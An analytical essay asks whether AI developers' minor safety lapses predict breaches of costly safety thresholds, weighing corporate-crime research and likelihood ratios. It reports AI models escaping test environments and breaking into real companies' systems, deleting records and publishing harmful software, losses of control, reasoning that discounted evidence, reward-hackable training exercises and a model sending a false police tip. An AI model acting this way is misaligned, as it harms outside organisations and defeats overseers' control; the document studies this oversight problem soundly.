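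Safety frameworks, which typically cover dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, began as voluntary promises. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

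Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says California's SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and not violate it or lie about it, according to Fortune (2026). The company may also change the plan, and if it weakens a promise before having to act on it, it hasn't broken the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. A list of lapses would leave out these changes, though they may matter more for safety than any late report.

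### Missing reports and late frameworks

The missing safety report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear example of a small lapse, though Google denied breaking its voluntary commitments. Companies have also missed deadlines for their safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the French company Mistral and a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, each promised to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025. Z.ai still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

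### An alleged breach of OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

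OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, according to Fortune. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report. But it published that report with the model, so outsiders saw the clarification too late to object before the release.

The lapse was much more serious if OpenAI's staff adopted this reading because the safeguards were inconvenient than if they had always read the framework this way and had only worded it badly. Outsiders can't tell which happened. Fortune reported that the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding seems to have followed. The similar accusation in September 2026, which OpenAI also disputes, concerned later models.

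### Models that entered outside systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment. They were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. One model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

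A company called Irregular had built the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connection beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem.

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic started looking for similar cases. It found three by the next day and published them on July 30. It found a fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The two victims it had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have heard of them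 if Anthropic hadn't looked.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account, which was too favourable to its own product even though the company had volunteered the information. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a flaw in the models, which it said had believed the real targets were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

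The Information, a technology news site, reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Irregular had also run that test, and its spokesperson said the fault was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

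The same mistake at the same supplier affected Anthropic and Meta, and may have affected Google, so these cases are not independent evidence that three developers are careless. But the developers chose to let a supplier run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned about the risks of using such models with reduced safeguards, even strictly for testing.

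A faulty setup doesn't explain every case. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had warnings before its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI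 later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the June 27 decision, the clearest example of staff failing to act on a warning, so OpenAI's own report is the main source on that decision.

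California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case is at an early stage.

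Four nonprofit groups filed a broader suit the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of further incidents, including an OpenAI agent entering an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. No court seems to have ruled on these claims either.

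### Failures in training

Anthropic has also reported failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. By spring 2026 it was creating training exercises faster than it could check them for flaws, such as letting a model pass by cheating. In April it stopped changing its exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Some flawed exercises still stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about them. Anthropic also reported accidentally training models on their written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

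A company that discloses its problems can look worse than one that has the same problems and says nothing. Corporate records have the same detection bias, but AI developers often decide how closely anyone can examine them.

### Disputes over an executive's candour

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that his conduct did not require his removal, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Florida has since sued OpenAI and Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT.

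### Scoring the companies

Two projects have tried to compare companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023, counting only behaviour that the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17% in the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference.

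A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company could guard its weights well and still score badly if it doesn't describe how. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more ground but relies more on opinion. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a company survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute and some of the experts also campaign for stricter control of AI. This may make the grades harsher overall, but it doesn't obviously explain the ranking.

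The index covers evidence collected through June 3, 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two companies with the highest grades were later the first two to announce that their models had broken into outside systems. The index may have missed weaknesses in their testing, companies with better safety practices may be more likely to find and disclose such incidents, or both.

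### How the lapses compare

| Lapse | Duty | Who decided | Who revealed it | Did it recur after notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report | Voluntary | Google | Outside critics | Not established |
| Z.ai's missing framework | Voluntary | Z.ai | Anyone could see it | Still missing in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's alleged breach of its framework | Legal | OpenAI | A watchdog group | Similar accusation in September, also disputed |
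| Break-ins by Claude in Irregular's tests | Voluntary test rules; legal breach alleged | Nobody on purpose; neither company checked the connection | Anthropic | Repeated before discovery; unclear since |
| Break-ins by Meta's and Google's models | Voluntary test rules; legal breach alleged | Apparently nobody on purpose | The press, then the companies | Unclear |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Legal breach alleged | On-call staff let the test continue | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, after internal warnings |
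| Anthropic's flawed training exercises | Voluntary | Reviewers dismissed warnings | Anthropic | Yes, some stayed in use |

The clearest evidence of staff failing to act on warnings comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic published about themselves. A company that published less would have fewer entries in the last column, even if its staff had failed to act on just as many warnings.

None of these lapses seems to have led to a conviction, fine or court finding so far. By the standard Kluin and colleagues use for corporate crime, California's suit is like an arrest. The Midas Project's accusation is closer to a customer complaint that a brokerage firm denies. Researchers who study corporate crime would probably exclude most of the lapses in the table from a count of proven violations.

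The break-ins are more like mine accidents than mine citations, because they happened whether or not a regulator was looking. But AI developers' numbers are much harder to compare than those of mines, which must report certain kinds of accident and whose numbers researchers can adjust for hours worked. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI gave no number of tests to go with its figure of more than 80 losses of control, which may include less serious events. Anthropic also found models taking advantage of faulty setups without harming any outside system, but it didn't count those among its four incidents. The counts therefore don't show that OpenAI's models misbehave 20 times as often.

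In their reports, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied evidence against themselves, as American factories do when they file water-pollution reports. But the factories can't choose what to measure, whereas Anthropic chose which transcripts to search and OpenAI chose which week the outside reviewers would examine.

The developers' record also provides little evidence about individuals. The decisions in the table involved on-call staff, reviewers, a supplier and unnamed managers, whereas a chief executive's speeding conviction reflects one person's conduct. Only the missing report and the missing framework are clearly minor. The break-ins harmed outsiders directly, so they are closer to the serious violations that researchers try to predict than to the small breaches used as warning signs.

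## Does the corporate evidence carry over to AI developers' safety conduct?

A developer that publishes a safety report late has failed at something cheap, while one whose model reaches a safety threshold may have to delay a product for weeks or months. Nobody seems to have tested whether late reports and similar lapses predict what a developer does at a threshold. Any forecast therefore has to borrow from research on other companies, which is reasonable only if:

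- the small lapse and the costly decision have a common cause, such as a chief executive who dislikes rules;
- the same people or routines govern both;
- the incentives are similar in both cases;
- developers' lapses differ enough for outsiders to tell the developers apart.

### A cheap duty and an expensive one

In August 2026 OpenAI faced an expensive safety decision in public when it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber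 risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading developer has slowed down because of what its own model could do.

OpenAI then confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and held back a large training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its new monitoring raised its computing needs by about 20%, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

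For the same model, OpenAI apparently skipped a much easier step. In May, to comply with California's SB 53, it had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI published no tiers for Astra or for the two other major releases since May. The Midas Project based its September accusation on this. OpenAI says it complies with the law, and it did assess Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

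If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI neglected an easy duty at about the same time as it carried out a demanding one. One would expect the opposite if both results came from a general disregard for rules.

This may not show much, because OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its evidence included a trap modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and chose the standard.

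The timing also makes the decision hard to interpret, since a company may be more cautious than usual just after a public disaster. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not because Astra had reached a threshold. The missing tiers may also matter more than ordinary paperwork because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

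Besides Astra, OpenAI also made a disputed threshold decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. According to Fortune, The Midas Project countered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI's record on burdensome thresholds therefore consists of this disputed case and Astra, where it seems to have complied.

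### Reasons to expect a link

Researchers have linked corporate offences that have much less in common than a late safety report and a missed threshold. Kedia and colleagues found that recalls and labour violations predicted false accounts, even though different staff usually handle each. At an AI developer, the same safety framework may cover both the report and the threshold, and some of the same staff probably work on both. Offenders in several of the corporate studies also tended to repeat the same type of offence, which is another reason to expect a stronger link at AI developers.

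The links between unrelated offences were small, and slightly closer scrutiny could explain them. There is also no direct evidence about late reports, since Choi and colleagues left late filing out of their study of securities breaches.

The California Attorney General makes a version of the common-cause argument in the suit against OpenAI. The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI also broke its own policies. If a court agreed, that would be good evidence that small and large failures at OpenAI share a cause. For now it is one side's allegation, made after the attack had happened.

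A link between minor misconduct and serious violations would also be more likely if the same few leaders stayed in control. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and each still runs his company. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The people who tolerated earlier lapses may therefore also make later decisions about safety thresholds.

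However, a chief executive may have had nothing to do with a late report. Outsiders can learn something about him from the delay only if he caused it, or knew about it and let it happen again. The staff who were responsible may also have left. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

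Commercial pressure could cause both kinds of failure. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. She blames the system, in which companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, rather than negligent people.

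She may be right, but a lapse doesn't necessarily identify a riskier developer. If competition doubled every developer's chances of filing late and of breaching a threshold, every developer would be more dangerous, but one that filed late would be no more dangerous than the rest. A late report is a warning about a particular company only if that company is under more pressure than its competitors or gives in to pressure more easily.

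### Drift towards disaster

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies research on industrial disasters to AI developers. "Normalisation of deviance" happens when people come to accept a practice that violates safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. The term comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was dangerous, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

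Barkett and colleagues argue that the same conditions exist at AI developers, including pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, and weak outside oversight. On this view, a small lapse matters because it makes the next one easier. If lapses escalate this way, preventing small ones might also prevent large ones.

The evidence for this comes from three disasters: *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases don't show how often drift ends in failure. Many organisations may have drifted in the same way and never had a disaster.

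Their argument also does little to support a forecast based on lapses. They say that normalisation works through following rules, not breaking them, and that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. If so, a developer that publishes every report on time could be in as much danger as one that publishes late, and missed deadlines would not help to predict failure.

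One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to check whether a developer's changes to safety policy follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. The test is sensible, but the most important recent changes are hard to classify.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a version that dropped several commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down and others didn't. That looks like drift. But Anthropic also said that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Changing the policy to remove an incentive against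 honest assessment looks more like learning.

OpenAI's August decision to rewrite its Preparedness Framework is just as ambiguous. It followed alarming test results and a serious security incident, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The test would work better on a long series of revisions than on one.

### Reasons to doubt the link

Most of the developers' lapses were broken promises, whereas the corporate studies mostly counted breaches of law. Missing a voluntary deadline may show less disregard for rules than breaking the law. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's policy change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments. He also accepted that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

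But thresholds are largely promises too, since developers can rewrite the frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow. The law also did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If a costly decision depends on whether a company keeps its word when no law forces it to, its record on smaller promises may be more relevant than its record of legal offences.

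Developers can rewrite their promises, which creates a different problem for the forecast. Unlike a speeding driver, who can't change the speed limit, a developer that expects to breach a threshold can remove it first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the February change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. It would therefore be better to forecast whether the developer takes the burdensome step, whatever its policy requires at the time, than whether it breaches the policy.

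Costly decisions also get more attention from senior staff. A junior employee might forget to publish a risk tier, but Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist both spoke publicly about the Astra slowdown. A company could neglect small duties because little depends on them and still be careful when the stakes are high.

Senior attention doesn't always help, though. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers argued against it in an emergency call with NASA administrators, who overruled them. Senior people are often under the most pressure to meet a schedule. Disasters can also begin with a decision that nobody thought was important. For example, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

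*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on safety culture to AI, describes culture as what allows a junior operator to override a senior one when safety requires it. Culture in this sense could be one link between small and large decisions, because staff who can't get a manager to delay a release by a day for a missing report probably can't get a training run stopped either. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a report was late because someone overruled the safety staff or because they were slow.

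There are also too few developers and too few threshold decisions to measure the link. Suppose nine developers each face one costly threshold, and two of the four with bad records breach theirs, as does one of the five with better records. The difference between these rates, 50% and 20%, would matter a great deal. But if the three breaches fell on the nine developers at random, at least two would land on the four with bad records about 40% of the time, so even a strong link could go undetected for years.

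This is a reason to be uncertain about the link, but not to assume there isn't one. An insurer with no data on a new model of car would start from data on similar cars. Someone judging an AI developer can likewise start from the evidence on other companies, as long as she allows that the link may be much weaker for AI developers.

Old lapses, even ones from 2024, may also lose their predictive value quickly because AI developers change so fast. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it within about a month of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. Axios noted a "script flip" in August, when OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

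A change in policy is easier to see than a change in habits. OpenAI released Astra without the risk tiers only weeks after asking for a stronger law. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating safety culture as a component a company can install, so new monitoring software is not good evidence that the culture has changed. Among financial advisers, the extra risk after an offence was still visible nine years later, though a company might change faster than an adviser because it can replace half its staff or rewrite its rules in a month.

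### What a lapse does to a forecast

Suppose an observer thinks a developer has a 20% chance of breaching its next costly threshold, then learns that the developer has a minor lapse on record. The new estimate depends on the lapse's likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 2, odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

| Likelihood ratio of the lapse | If the chance was 5% | If it was 20% | If it was 50% |
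|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no link) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 4.4 | 19% | 52% | 81% |

All the starting chances are illustrative, because nobody knows how often developers breach costly thresholds. The ratios come from the study of chief executives' private offences, which gave 2 for minor offences and 4.4 for legal records of any kind. They are rough even for accounting fraud, and nothing shows that a late safety report is as informative as a traffic conviction. A careful observer would probably choose a ratio between 1 and 2 for a single minor lapse, so the starting estimate would matter more than the lapse.

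The Astra case is only weak evidence about which ratio is right. If lapses like OpenAI's had a ratio of 4.4, OpenAI would still have had a 48% chance of complying, compared with 80% if there were no link. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely beforehand would give the 4.4 ratio a 37% chance after seeing OpenAI comply.

Even a ratio of 2 is possible only if some developers have no lapse on record. Google released a model without its safety report, Z.ai missed the deadline for its framework, and Axios reports that every major AI lab has had cyber incidents. If every developer has a lapse on record, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. The ratio was also 1 for the 50 large American companies, because all of them had violations.

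The developers differ in other ways. Their average scores in the Future of Life Institute's index ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where an A is worth 4. An observer can therefore look at how often a developer lapses, how much harm results, and whether it repeats a lapse after being told about it. Repetition seems the most useful, because a lapse is less likely to be an accident once the company knows about the problem.

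Suppose, again using invented figures, that 60% of developers that will breach a threshold have repeated a lapse after a warning, compared with 20% of the others. Repeating a lapse would then raise a 20% estimate to 43%, and correcting it would lower the estimate to 11%. Unlike the mere existence of a lapse, the developer's response can move the estimate in either direction.

An observer could easily overcount OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which affected three releases. A single decision not to use the tiers probably produced all three omissions, so together they should count for little more than one. Treating them as three separate warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would give a combined ratio of 8 and raise a 20% estimate to 67%. The omissions also aren't evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning about the tiers, because they came before the Midas Project's public accusation in September,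 and its February accusation concerned a different duty. If OpenAI leaves the tiers out again now, that will be more informative.

### Developers that report their own failures

A count of published lapses is misleading when some developers disclose much more than others. If a careful developer has four lapses in a year and publishes three, while a careless one has ten and publishes two, the careful developer will have the longer public record.

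Something like this may be happening already. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-. Meta got a D+, and the other five companies got a D or a D-. Much of what outsiders know about developers' failures comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. The companies with the lowest grades could have just as many failures.

A voluntary report might even be a good sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of developers that will respect a threshold disclose a near miss that nobody else knows about, and only 20% of those that will breach it do so. The likelihood ratio of a disclosure is then one-third, which would lower a 20% estimated chance of a breach to about 8%. The near miss itself could be bad enough to cancel out that reduction, but an observer who automatically counts every disclosure against the developer could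 raise the estimate when it should fall.

A developer deserves more credit for reporting a failure unprompted than for admitting it to an investigator. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, although it started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General. OpenAI gave its figure of more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's office, which alleges that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies also choose how to describe their failures, and Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was too favorable to its models.

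Counting broken promises has a similar flaw, because a developer can avoid breaking promises by not making any. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, so neither can violate one. A developer that makes ten specific commitments and breaks two may well be safer than one that makes none. A fair comparison would list what every developer ought to do and record whether each developer did it, promised it but didn't do it, or did neither.

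*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closer to this. It gives companies credit only for public conduct, so staying silent lowers a company's score instead of protecting it.

Common reporting duties would reduce both problems. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say California needs to ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident and the number of tests it had run, outsiders could compare incident rates, as researchers do for mines. A developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, though someone would still have to detect the violation.

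Barkett and colleagues recommend a different system, modelled on American aviation, in which people can report safety problems anonymously and without blame. That would probably bring in more reports, because employees and companies would have less to fear. It would help developers learn from each other's mistakes, but outsiders couldn't use anonymous reports to tell which developer is most likely to breach a threshold.
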